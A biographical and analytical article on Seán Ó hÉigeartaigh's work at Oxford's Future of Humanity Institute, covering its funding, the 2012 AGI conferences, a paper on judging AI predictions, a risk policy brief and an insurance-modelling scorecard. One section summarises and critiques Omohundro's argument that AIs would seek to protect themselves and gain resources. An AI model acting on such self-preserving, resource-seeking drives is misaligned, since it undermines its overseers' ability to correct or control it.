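# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2011–2015

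## The institute and the job he took there in 2011

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a researcher at the University of Cambridge, where he directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme. He works on AI governance, the study and making of the rules, institutions and agreements that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. According to the Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy's profile *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, he runs projects that build cooperation on AI governance with research leaders in China, co-chairs the governance programme of the World AI Conference, and has advised the OECD, the United Nations and British ministers. He was the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival.

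Ó hÉigeartaigh was a geneticist until September 2011, when he took a job at Oxford managing a research programme on future technology. The programme shared its director and offices with a small group called the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and he worked for one or both until April 2015. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in its profile *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, credits him with "a central role" since 2011 in international research on the long-term effects of AI, and lists the Oxford programme first among his contributions. The centre employs him and so has reason to praise him, but the starting date is sound. His professional record in AI begins at Oxford, so understanding where his approach to governing AI came from requires looking at what he did there.

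### FHI when he arrived

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist. Martin had just given Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. The journalist Tom Ough writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that FHI's share was enough to pay a few people for three years. The money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which funds research across the university's departments.

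That left FHI with two parent bodies, the Martin School and Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy (the Faculty). The Martin School funded FHI and wanted its institutes to have some effect outside academia, so they had to be able to answer what Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls the "so what?" question. Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, joined in 2006, stayed to the end and wrote the institute's final report. FHI belonged to the Faculty as its department and held its money in an account there. Some of FHI's early hires also had to make sense to academics from outside the institute who sat on the appointment panels.

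Sandberg counts three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the institute's first years, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in his *Curriculum Vitae*, puts the full-time staff at five when he came. They worked on temporary contracts in Littlegate House, an office block that Ough calls ugly, and moved downstairs to larger rooms there in about 2011. Nobody had to teach. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted his researchers to get on with their work "with the smallest possible number of distractions", so somebody else had to deal with those distractions.

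Much of their work concerned existential risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, gives the definition that scholars use: a risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The second half of the definition covers disasters that people survive. In *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, he gave the journalist Richard Sergay an example as CSER's director, describing a nuclear war that damages the planet so badly that the survivors struggle to rebuild civilisation. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people but ended in full recovery would fall outside the definition. Asteroids and supervolcanoes count too, but he told Sergay that they come very rarely. Human power has grown, so CSER concentrates on new technologies and on the damage people do to the planet.

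FHI's first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, and the Oxford researchers took the part on improving people's mental abilities. AI was not yet the institute's main subject. Sandberg writes that the enhancement work was winding down by 2010. The topic still interested academics and the public, but its likely effect over the coming years looked minor compared with that of global catastrophes and AI.

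Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009. Its chapter on AI grew into a research project of its own and eventually into *Superintelligence*, the bestseller he published in 2014. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, where the organisers circulated an early manuscript of the book and Demis Hassabis spoke for DeepMind, then a new company. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

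Ó hÉigeartaigh arrived eight months after that conference, while the institute was still turning to AI, a change he did not cause. If he had come in 2007, his colleagues would have been working on cognitive enhancement, which was arguably closer to his own subject, and he might have had a rather different career.

### From yeast genomes to Oxford

Ó hÉigeartaigh's degrees are all from Trinity College Dublin. He lists a first-class degree in human genetics (2006), a first-class postgraduate diploma in statistics (2007), and a doctorate in genome evolution from the Wolfe Bioinformatics Laboratory. He also held a Foundation Scholarship there from 2004 to 2009.

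His doctoral work produced SearchDOGS, software that finds genes biologists missed when marking the genes in a genome. It uses a database of matching stretches of genome that related species inherited from a common ancestor. If one yeast has a gene at a certain spot and a related yeast appears to have none there, that spot is a good place to look for a missed gene. According to the Cambridge Forum for Sustainability and the Environment's profile *Dr Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, the software had found more than a thousand missing genes across yeast species.

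Trinity awarded him the doctorate in June 2012, nine months after he started at Oxford. He still published in genetics after the move, with a paper on gene finding in *Candida* yeasts in 2013 and one on a version of SearchDOGS for bacteria in 2014.

Why he left the field is undocumented. His curriculum vitae and Cambridge profiles list the doctorate and the Oxford job without connecting them, and the introduction to an interview in Vision's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) goes straight from the doctorate to his post as director of CSER. Synthetic biology is one of the technologies that worry people who study existential risk, and a genome scientist might well come to the subject through it, but he may just as well have seen the job advertised and found it appealing.

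### The programme and the two posts

He held two overlapping posts at Oxford. From September 2011 to April 2014 he was academic project manager of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology (the future technology programme). From September 2013 to April 2015 he was senior academic manager of FHI as a whole, including its constituent programmes. The second post took up less of his time towards the end. In April 2014 he was already moving most of his working week to Cambridge and planned to keep a fifth of his time for FHI.

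The programme ran from 2011 to 2015 on a grant from the Martin School, with Bostrom as director. According to the Oxford Martin School's page *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, it aimed to make useful forecasts, thirty to fifty years ahead, of where powerful new technologies were heading and what their limits were, and to work out how societies should prepare for them. The researchers were to study a few technologies closely, including machine superintelligence, and to cover human enhancement, synthetic biology and biosecurity, and surveillance more broadly. They were also to take up the more philosophical questions of how to get better at predicting technological change and how to guide progress so that people get the benefits without the catastrophes.

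The Oxford Martin School lists genomics among the programme's fields of expertise, along with moral philosophy, decision theory, economics, nanotechnology and several others. That might explain why Ó hÉigeartaigh, a geneticist, worked there, or genomics may be on the list because he had joined. The School wrote the description after the programme had produced its best-known results.

He officially began as the manager of one programme, but the programme and the institute had little separation in practice. Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, interviewed him in 2014 about what the institute would do with more money. In his notes, *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, Beckstead (2014) calls both the programme and the institute FHI because they shared a director and premises.

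Beckstead describes him as responsible for much of the institute's day-to-day running and, with Bostrom, for its medium- and long-term strategy. One of his main goals was to take over many of a director's usual duties, such as management and meetings with funders, so that Bostrom could spend his time on his own research and on deciding what FHI should study. This put into practice Bostrom's wish for an institute without distractions, starting with Bostrom himself.

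FHI then had only two academic or project managers, half of an administrator's time and half of a personal assistant's. They handled management, promotion, fundraising and events, and helped with research, for sixteen researchers, associates and regular collaborators. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought more support staff would substantially raise the institute's output, including Bostrom's. The staff numbers are factual, but he gave this opinion while making a case for funding, and Beckstead warned readers that, as an FHI employee himself, he was probably inclined to ask easy questions.

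Organising events was a large part of the job. Ó hÉigeartaigh says he organised the second Winter Intelligence Conference, in December 2012, and describes it as the largest meeting in Europe up to then on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. When he moved on, he handed his responsibilities to two people, a director of research and a director of operations.

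In his curriculum vitae, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls his second post a "deputy directorial role", and elsewhere in the document he applies that description to all four years. Sandberg, writing warmly about him a decade later, describes him more modestly as "our very capable administrator". According to Beckstead's notes, Ó hÉigeartaigh shared responsibility for strategy with the director in 2014, which made him a deputy in practice. For 2011 and 2012, the only evidence that he was a deputy is his own account, and his title then was project manager.

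### The head of administration

The job also included keeping on good terms with the university, though this is not in any of the formal descriptions. By all the accounts Ough gathered, Bostrom spent little time on relations with the Faculty.

By Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, when he arrived in 2011 the Faculty had a head of administration who more or less ran the place, and people at FHI saw him as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh got to know him, and the two began meeting once a month to find ways for FHI to do what it wanted, which fixed the problem. Nearly all of it was possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell somebody who needed to know. Skipping these steps had made a great deal of extra work for him.

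After that, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines. The administrator once helped a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with an unexpected visa problem. It was Easter Monday, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was sure no other administrator in Oxford was working.

This is Ó hÉigeartaigh's own recollection, written in 2024, some thirteen years after the events. He was no longer certain of the administrator's first name. He was also taking part in a public dispute over who was to blame for FHI's closure that April, and the story supports his argument that the Faculty was reasonable if you treated it reasonably. The administrator has left no account of his own.

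Still, he had described his role in much the same way before FHI closed. In an earlier debate about whether Bostrom should stay on as director, he wrote as Sean_o_h on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. He recalled that he could "regularly shut down ideas I thought foolish or unnecessarily annoying to the university", and that he had put time into FHI's relations with Oxford, which "seemed to keep things on the rails". He added that this had taken some stubbornness, because Bostrom was stubborn too. Both accounts are his own, so they are not independent evidence, but the earlier one makes it unlikely that he invented the role for the later dispute.

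He expected that monthly meetings would not have built that kind of goodwill in FHI's later years, because the frictions had become too entrenched.

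## Research and policy papers, 2012–2014

### Two conferences at St Anne's

In December 2012, Ó hÉigeartaigh organised two conferences at St Anne's College, Oxford, which FHI advertised together as the Winter Intelligence Conference. AGI-12, the fifth in a series, was for researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most AI researchers at the time worked on narrow tasks, but the organisers' announcement, in PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*, called for a return to the field's original ambition of building thinking machines. AGI-Impacts, held on the afternoons of 10 and 11 December, was for people who wanted to work out what would happen if AGI were built.

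Anyone who registered for AGI-12 could attend AGI-Impacts free. Vincent Müller (2014) writes in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that about 150 people attended AGI-12 and that the vast majority also went to AGI-Impacts. This let FHI present its concerns to the people whose work it was worried about. At AGI-12, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden spoke on creativity and Bostrom on how to control a superintelligence. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, and Steve Omohundro, a machine-learning researcher, gave the keynotes at AGI-Impacts. In his paper for the conference volume, Omohundro argued that a program built only to win at chess could end up robbing banks to get more resources. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence*, the Singularity Institute, an AI-risk group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered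 $1,000 for the best paper on making AGI safe.

Müller, who ran the academic side with Bostrom, credits Ó hÉigeartaigh with leading the organisational work. This confirms in print a claim that would otherwise rest on Ó hÉigeartaigh's curriculum vitae. Müller keeps this credit separate from the academic work, which included choosing 11 papers from 39 submissions.

Nine of the talks became articles in a journal issue that Müller edited. In his editorial, he worried that writing about the risks of a machine nobody had built could come to look like theology. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote one of the nine articles, which addressed that problem directly.

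### A toolbox for judging AI predictions

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for a way to tell good predictions about AI from bad ones before the outcomes were known. Armstrong, who was at FHI, and Sotala both wrote on the risks of AGI. They had started the project without Ó hÉigeartaigh, the third author, and their 2012 paper, *How We're Predicting AI*, had already analysed the forecast data and proposed some of the methods. The 2014 paper mainly added five case studies.

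They define a prediction as any statement about future AI that events could prove false, and they sort predictions into four types. Timelines give dates for milestones. Scenarios describe what would follow if some condition held, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI were cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans are claims that a certain method will work, such as scanning a human brain and running the scan on a computer. The last type covers claims about obstacles and about the field as a whole, including that AI is impossible.

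They also sort predictions by the method behind them, because each method can go wrong in its own way.

| Method | What it relies on | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Known causes, as in physics | Examine the assumptions and vary the numbers |
| Non-causal model | A trend that continues, with no account of why | Imagine history going differently and see if the trend would still hold |
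| Outside view | Similar cases, grouped together | Ask why these cases belong together |
| Philosophical argument | Reasoning about minds and machines | Extract a claim that events could refute, and look for hidden assumptions |
| Expert judgement | An expert's feel for the field | Ask if the task lets experts learn from feedback, and check their record |
| Non-expert judgement | The opinion of an outsider | Judge the prediction alone, as if somebody else had made it |

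They devised their own test for non-causal models and expected to refine it. They applied it to the economist Robin Hanson's argument that past revolutions, such as farming and industry, form a pattern that helps to date the next one. But Europe without its coal might have industrialised much later, and a different climate might have delayed farming. If the dates could so easily have been different, it is hard to see why their pattern should help to date the next revolution. Moore's law, the exponential growth in computing power, does better on the test. It is difficult to imagine a technological civilisation surviving the past fifty years without it, except perhaps one without a free market. The test still depends on judgement about which alternative histories are plausible.

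To assess when experts are reliable, they used a list from the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that the nature of the task matters more than anything about the expert. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. People forecasting the arrival of AI have almost none of these advantages.

They also distinguish "grind" from "insight". People can predict quite well how long a job will take if it needs only effort and money. It is much harder to predict when someone will have a new idea, and their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when they wrote. If building AI is as hard as solving the Riemann hypothesis, they argue, any predicted date needs much larger error bars.

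### Kurzweil's predictions, step by step

Armstrong and colleagues apply most of their methods to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. They classify the book as a mixture of timelines and scenarios, based on models and Kurzweil's own judgement. They then assess his expertise. He knew computing, having built systems for recognising speech and text. He was not a cosmologist or evolutionary biologist, but he claimed that his "Law of Accelerating Returns" explained the pace of evolution as well as that of technology.

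They then consider how history might have gone differently. A meteor or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed life on Earth by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have ended European progress before the Renaissance. Accepting the law means denying that such events would have mattered much. They conclude that the law is best seen as a literary device, though they find a narrower version about computing alone acceptable for the same reasons as Moore's law.

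They also tested Kurzweil's record. They split his predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to assess them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. In 531 assessments, the volunteers rated statements true 27% of the time, weakly true 15%, weakly false 14% and false 32%, and could not classify the rest. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had credited himself with 102 correct predictions out of 108, or 127 out of 147.

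Armstrong and colleagues call the combined 42% impressive, and advise readers to trust Kurzweil's model of exponential progress more than his judgement, since he seems to learn little from his mistakes. The advice is sensible, but the praise is less well supported. How good 42% is depends on how surprising the predictions were in 1999, which Armstrong and colleagues judged only from a "subjective overview", the kind of unaided judgement they warn against elsewhere. A second group of volunteers, working online without randomised lists, rated 57% of the statements false or weakly false.

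### Dartmouth, Dreyfus, Searle and Omohundro

One of the other cases is a 1955 proposal by four leading scientists, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for a summer project at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on getting machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems reserved for humans or improve themselves. Despite their excellent credentials and carefully divided plan, they badly underestimated the difficulty. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet completed the tasks. Now, about seventy years after the project, AI systems can do most of them.

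Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, compared the field to alchemy in 1965. He correctly predicted that optimism about AI would fade, and he saw why ambiguous language would give computers so much trouble. He went too far in suggesting that computers were already near their limits. By any reasonable test in 1965, the Dartmouth scientists should have been more reliable than Dreyfus. Armstrong and colleagues admit this and conclude that their tools provide only weak evidence about whom to believe.

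Armstrong and colleagues had difficulty finding any prediction in John Searle's argument. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. Searle accepted that a machine might behave exactly like a person, so his argument seems to rule nothing out. Armstrong and colleagues instead drew three predictions from the intuitions behind it. The first was that the AI of the day, which manipulated symbols with labels like "block" and "red", would fail, and it did. The second was that philosophers' progress on what understanding is would help people design AI. They also counted this as correct, on thinner evidence. The third was that a team building AI from brain-like parts would beat a team copying the mind's functions in software. They thought it too early to judge the third, but the leading AI systems of 2026 run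 on ordinary digital chips, which counts against it.

The last case, the most relevant to FHI's own concerns, is Omohundro's 2008 argument that AIs with almost any goal would try to improve themselves, protect themselves and gain resources, because doing so would help them achieve that goal. Armstrong and colleagues split this into a weak claim, that AIs could develop such drives, and a strong claim, that they very probably would. They found the weak claim almost certainly true.

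The strong claim relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. Others can get an agent that does not choose this way to give up assets for nothing. Omohundro inferred that AIs would turn themselves into maximisers. Armstrong and colleagues replied that people are not maximisers either, and sometimes buy extended warranties without going bankrupt. An AI might also refuse to rewrite itself to avoid losing values that it could not put into a formula. They still thought Omohundro's picture was useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, because designers could explain how their own system would differ from it.

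As further evidence that AI could be dangerous, they note that defenders of this idea found a flaw in every easy solution critics proposed. This deserves less weight than they give it, because the defenders themselves judged whether the solutions failed.

Their general conclusions are that all the predictors were overconfident and that models predict better than intuition. Five predictions chosen for their fame could hardly establish the second conclusion alone. Most of the support for it comes from the cited psychological research.

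### When will AI arrive?

The timeline forecasts came from a collection of 257 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of MIRI had found online. Of these, 95 gave dates for human-level AI. Armstrong and colleagues reported that the dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even after they excluded dates beyond 2100. More than a third of the forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and old forecasts that had already failed looked much like current ones. Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence for the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They also reported that experts' forecasts were no different from non-experts', with a standard deviation of 26 years compared with 27.

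That last finding was a mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, but did have one for predictions that rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert's opinion with no reasons given. That column had 62 predictions marked and 33 unmarked, the same as the numbers of experts and non-experts that Armstrong and Sotala had reported. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups.

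Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error. It dates from their 2012 paper, but the 2014 paper, which Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, repeats the result. Armstrong then re-sorted the forecasters by field and found that 54% of AGI researchers' forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removes duplicates and other doubtful entries from the data, leaving 65 predictions. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for the 16 other AI researchers. The groups are small, but their forecasts do appear to differ.

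In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) argues that the main conclusion survives because experts still disagree widely, many old forecasts have failed, and psychologists would not expect anyone to become good at predicting AI. He is right, because a gap between two groups doesn't show that either is accurate, and people who choose to work on AGI presumably already think it feasible. The Maes-Garreau result also held up. In the cleaned data, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI was -0.017, practically zero. The tendency to predict AI in 15 to 25 years is less secure as a claim about all forecasters, since AI researchers outside AGI were almost as likely to predict a wait of over 75 years as one of 10 to 25.

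### Advice to governments

In the Future of Humanity Institute's policy brief *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (September 2014), Ó hÉigeartaigh and six others told policymakers that waiting until a dangerous technology looks close is a poor plan if nobody can predict when it will arrive. They pointed out that Hiroshima came only six years after Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. They also described four technologies that might do as much harm and be harder to control. Terrorists could use synthetic biology to make something worse than smallpox. A single country could damage the climate by trying to cool the planet. People could use home fabricators to get around arms control, and whoever controlled an AGI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

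Governments had done little to prevent global catastrophes for several reasons. Protection from a global catastrophe benefits everybody, so no country captures much of the value of paying for it. People usually attend to a risk after something has gone wrong, which might be too late for a global catastrophe. The cost of regulation falls on a few industries that can lobby against it, while the benefits are spread thinly and are invisible when the rules work. Many of the people who would benefit are not yet born, and politicians face elections every few years.

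The brief also estimates the expected cost of the danger. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a 3% discount rate, all future output is worth 70 ÷ 0.03, or more than $2,000 trillion, today. A 10% chance of catastrophe over a century is about 0.1% a year. If the catastrophe destroyed only a tenth of the value of future output, the expected loss would be $2,000 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1, or $200 billion a year. The 10% comes from a poll at FHI's own 2008 conference on global risks, and people who attend such conferences probably worry about these risks more than most. A 1% chance would still give an expected loss of $20 billion a year.

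The brief's section on AI has a similar problem. It cites a survey in which leading researchers gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but doesn't warn that such estimates are unreliable. Five months earlier, Ó hÉigeartaigh had published a paper concluding that timeline predictions contain little useful information.

Most of the early recommendations were about learning more and preparing institutions, because so much was uncertain. Governments should pay scientists to report on dangers in their own fields, add these risks to national risk registers, and commission an independent review like the Stern Review on climate change. They should also set up a contact point where researchers could report safety concerns anonymously, and require laboratories doing dangerous work to insure against catastrophic accidents. The longer-term proposals were more specific, especially on biology. Companies that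 make DNA to order should screen orders and check customers' identities, and governments should fund vaccines and drugs that doctors could adapt quickly to new diseases. The only measure specific to AI was a subsidy for safe virtual environments in which to develop and test it.

The authors are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who wrote what, although Ó hÉigeartaigh's training in genetics would have been useful for the biology.

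FHI thought the brief a success. In notes from April 2014, months before the public version came out, Beckstead lists it among the institute's achievements as "well-received and shared within the UK government". Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the government had requested it and that the online version is redacted. In *Good policy ideas that won't happen (yet)* (2014), Niel Bowerman adds that senior civil servants, advisers and politicians read it. All three men helped write the brief. Bowerman is the most convincing of them because he also reports a failure: related proposals to improve policymakers' knowledge of these risks had proved premature, as academics did not yet agree on what the problem was.

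The first annual report of Mark Walport, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, published in November 2014, provides firmer evidence of official interest. Its accompanying volume of evidence included a chapter by Beckstead and Ord (2014), *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*. They treat the AI survey more carefully than the brief does, noting that only 29 of 100 researchers had replied and that building AI does not make somebody good at forecasting its effects.

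Their chapter includes a one-page case study by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate. Spraying sulphates into the high atmosphere might cool the planet, but stopping suddenly might cause catastrophic warming, so a country that started could find itself unable to stop. One nation, or even one rich person, could make that choice for everyone. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that the world can at least decline to use geoengineering for now. They expect commercial pressure to drive the development of other risky technologies, so the task would be to steer it. They name AI as another technology that no country could keep within its borders.

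Walport, however, warned against the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology may have unforeseen consequences that threaten humanity, according to the Royal Society of Biology's *Innovation and GM* (2014).

### Press work and the programme's best-known publications

Ó hÉigeartaigh also spoke to the public and to officials. His curriculum vitae lists a BBC interview on how humans might become extinct, which he says was among the BBC website's most-read articles of 2013, and a 2014 *New York Times* opinion piece on misleading Hollywood films about global warming. That year he also talked to the BBC about killer robots, gave a TEDx talk in Belgium, and spoke about foresight in biotechnology at a closed workshop for British and German policymakers. He writes that officials from Britain, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore and the United States consulted him on subjects from technology policy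 to counter-terrorism. The full list is available only on request, and according to Beckstead's notes, FHI could not make much of its policy work public. By 2014 he was also working for CSER, so not all of this work can be credited to FHI.

Other people wrote the best-known publications of the programme he managed. Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over different jobs. Their work led to the claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk, which Sandberg calls "widely cited (and misunderstood)". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached a far larger audience than the papers on prediction. According to the Oxford Martin School, Bill Gates and Elon Musk were among those who recommended it, and Musk later gave $10 million for research on AI risk.

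## Paying for the institute, 2012–2015

In 2015, the year Ó hÉigeartaigh left, FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the first round of grants from the Future of Life Institute, another organisation working on existential risk. FHI had much less money for most of his time there, and its funders restricted nearly all of it to particular projects.

### Where the money came from

James Martin's original grant and its extensions totalled £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, according to Sandberg. In 2011 the Martin School agreed to fund the future technology programme, which brought in £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, and a private donor added £225,000. The insurer Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on systemic risk, the risk that many firms fail together because they share a weakness. Private individuals gave £760,000 before 2016.

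Sandberg says that 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. If the £225,000 was one of the private gifts, his figures add up to about £4.2 million and match those percentages almost exactly. But they leave out the European Union's grant for the enhancement project, so they don't cover everything FHI received.

FHI was short of money in November 2012, according to *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI. The institute had seven full-time researchers and was paying two of them, Armstrong and Sandberg, from unassigned funds until it could find grants for them. Armstrong called the prospects for academic funding "a bit iffy, with some possible hopes", but Ó hÉigeartaigh was more optimistic.

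He told Beckstead that by April 2014 the annual budget was about £700,000, which paid for twelve staff, nine of them researchers. More than 80% came from two large projects, one ending in August 2015 and the other in April 2016. Those dates fit the future technology programme and the Amlin collaboration. FHI had no guaranteed grant income after those projects ended, though it expected to win more grants. Its reserves were about £100,000, enough to run it for seven weeks.

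### What a researcher cost

A year of a researcher's time cost FHI about £55,000 in salary, national insurance, pension, office rent and basic expenses, including £8,000 that the university charged for its services. Travel, conferences and a share of the administrators' and supervisors' time raised this to about £77,000. Ó hÉigeartaigh estimated that a researcher wrote about four papers a year as sole or main author, so each paper cost about £14,000 to £19,000. Research councils had to pay a much higher rate, which the university usually waived for private donors.

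Private money was also more useful because FHI could choose what to spend it on. Bostrom and Dewey could work almost entirely on what they thought most important, and a donor, Alexander Tamas, was paying for Dewey's fellowship. The other researchers could mostly do the same, but were under "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders". Sandberg quotes a complaint from someone at FHI that pursuing academic grants forced people to do less relevant work. The same person worried that private donors would see this less relevant work and decide not to give, which would leave FHI pursuing even more grants.

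Ó hÉigeartaigh gave Beckstead a list of what FHI would do with more money. About £60,000 would pay for things that academic funders rarely support, such as prizes for student theses and flights for journalists. It would also build up the reserves, which FHI had recently run down to keep two researchers who were between grants. With about £600,000, FHI could hire support staff, extend researchers' contracts and replace the grant that paid Bostrom's salary, which was due to end in August 2015. About £3 million would pay for detailed studies of particular risks, including synthetic biology and nuclear war.

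He also said FHI had lost good people for lack of money. It had advertised a job about eighteen months earlier and found four applicants it wanted, but could afford to hire only one. Beckstead suggested, in the questions he sent before the interview, that FHI had wanted to hire him but couldn't afford to.

### Why an insurer went to philosophers

Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate what a hurricane or flood might cost them. An insurer enters each building's address and the sum insured. The model combines these with the probabilities of storms of different strengths and the damage each would do. It then estimates the average yearly loss and rarer, larger losses, such as the loss the insurer should exceed in only one year in 200.

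Good models are expensive to build, so many insurers license them from a few specialist companies. If a popular model underestimates floods, all the insurers that rely on it will charge too little and hold too little money for claims. Banks had made a similar mistake with mortgages before the crash of 2007–2008. JB Crozet, Amlin's head of underwriting modelling, told the insurance magazine Leader's Edge (2015) that when the banks' model turned out to be wrong, "the whole market went at the same time".

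In an invented example, ten insurers each have a 10% chance of using a badly wrong model. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least five are wrong at once is about 0.16% (the sum of C(10,k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 5 to 10). If all ten share one model, the chance that they are all wrong at once is 10%, about sixty times as high. Each insurer's own chance of being wrong is still 10%, so none of them would notice the extra danger by looking only at its own business.

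A second model would only partly help. If five insurers used one model and five used the other, the chance of all ten being wrong would fall to 1%, but the chance of at least five being wrong would rise to 19%. Real models also tend to share errors, because their makers fit them to the same historical records.

The collaboration's main product was *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, a white paper by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party that appeared in November 2015. Its contributors included insurers, brokers, companies that sell models, a Bank of England actuary and six Oxford researchers. They describe several ways in which people make the problem worse. A manager who chooses the same model as everyone else is unlikely to be blamed if it fails. Regulators want an insurer to use its approved model for important decisions, which discourages it from relying on a different one.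 Underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price, can lose their judgement if they always follow a model and never find out how good their own estimates would have been. On the last point, the working party cites James Shanteau, the psychologist whose work Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors had used to assess AI forecasters.

### The scorecard

The working party designed a scorecard to help an insurer judge how much its own modelling adds to the danger for the whole market. The insurer rates itself from 0 (best) to 5 (worst) on ten factors, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results and divides by five. The worst possible score is 100. The last two columns give a fictional company's ratings in two successive years.

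| Factor | Weight | What the insurer estimates | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 7 | Share of data from reliable, first-hand sources | 2 | 1 |
| Data granularity | 9 | Share of data without the detail the model expects | 2 | 2 |
| Model diversity | 14 | How evenly results depend on different models or parts of models | 3 | 3 |
| Model shopping | 9 | Share of model choices made on scientific merit and fitness for the job | 3 | 2 |
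| Model market | 11 | Share of models with fewer than three suppliers | 5 | 3 |
| Autopilot | 10 | Share of model reports that come too often for anyone to review | 3 | 3 |
| Error checking | 7 | Chance that somebody carefully checks a normal-looking decision | 4 | 4 |
| Control of modelling | 5 | Share of the process with good controls and documentation | 2 | 3 |
| Risk diversification | 14 | How evenly the business is spread across different risks | 3 | 4 |
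| Market competition | 14 | Share of business where prices can fall over 30% below the calculated price | 3 | 3 |

The insurer measures model diversity and risk diversification with normalised entropy, −Σxᵢ ln xᵢ ÷ ln n, where xᵢ is the share of each of n models or risks. This equals 1 if all the shares are the same and 0 if everything depends on one model or risk. The fictional company uses three models but relies on one of them five times as much as on each of the others, so the shares are 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71. The entropy is 0.72, which earns a rating of 3.

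The company's total falls from 61.6 to 57.8. The biggest improvement comes from new models entering the market, which the company did not cause. The company loses much of this gain by concentrating its business on fewer kinds of risk.

The working party had too little data on past failures to calculate the weights statistically, so it combined evidence from three other methods. Experts gave their opinions in several rounds, seeing the group's answers after each one. FHI also simulated the insurance market and ran a pilot experiment on underwriters' biases. The resulting weights make little difference in the example. If every factor had a weight of 10, the company's total would drop from 60 to 56, almost the same fall as with the working party's weights. The working party notes that equal weights often work well if experts have chosen the right factors.

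The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party advised against using the scores to regulate or compare insurers, because companies would learn to get good scores without becoming safer. It mainly hoped that people filling in the scorecard would notice weaknesses in how they used models. That seems about right, since nobody had yet checked the method against real market data. The scorecard is a good list of questions, but an insurer shouldn't give much weight to a four-point fall in its score.

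### His part in the collaboration

CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, credits Ó hÉigeartaigh with establishing the Amlin collaboration. He claims slightly less in his curriculum vitae, which lists it as one of three projects that he "led or [was] centrally involved in" setting up. He also chaired the collaboration's steering committee. He deserves credit for the partnership more than for the scorecard, because he is not among the white paper's contributors and it came out seven months after he left Oxford.

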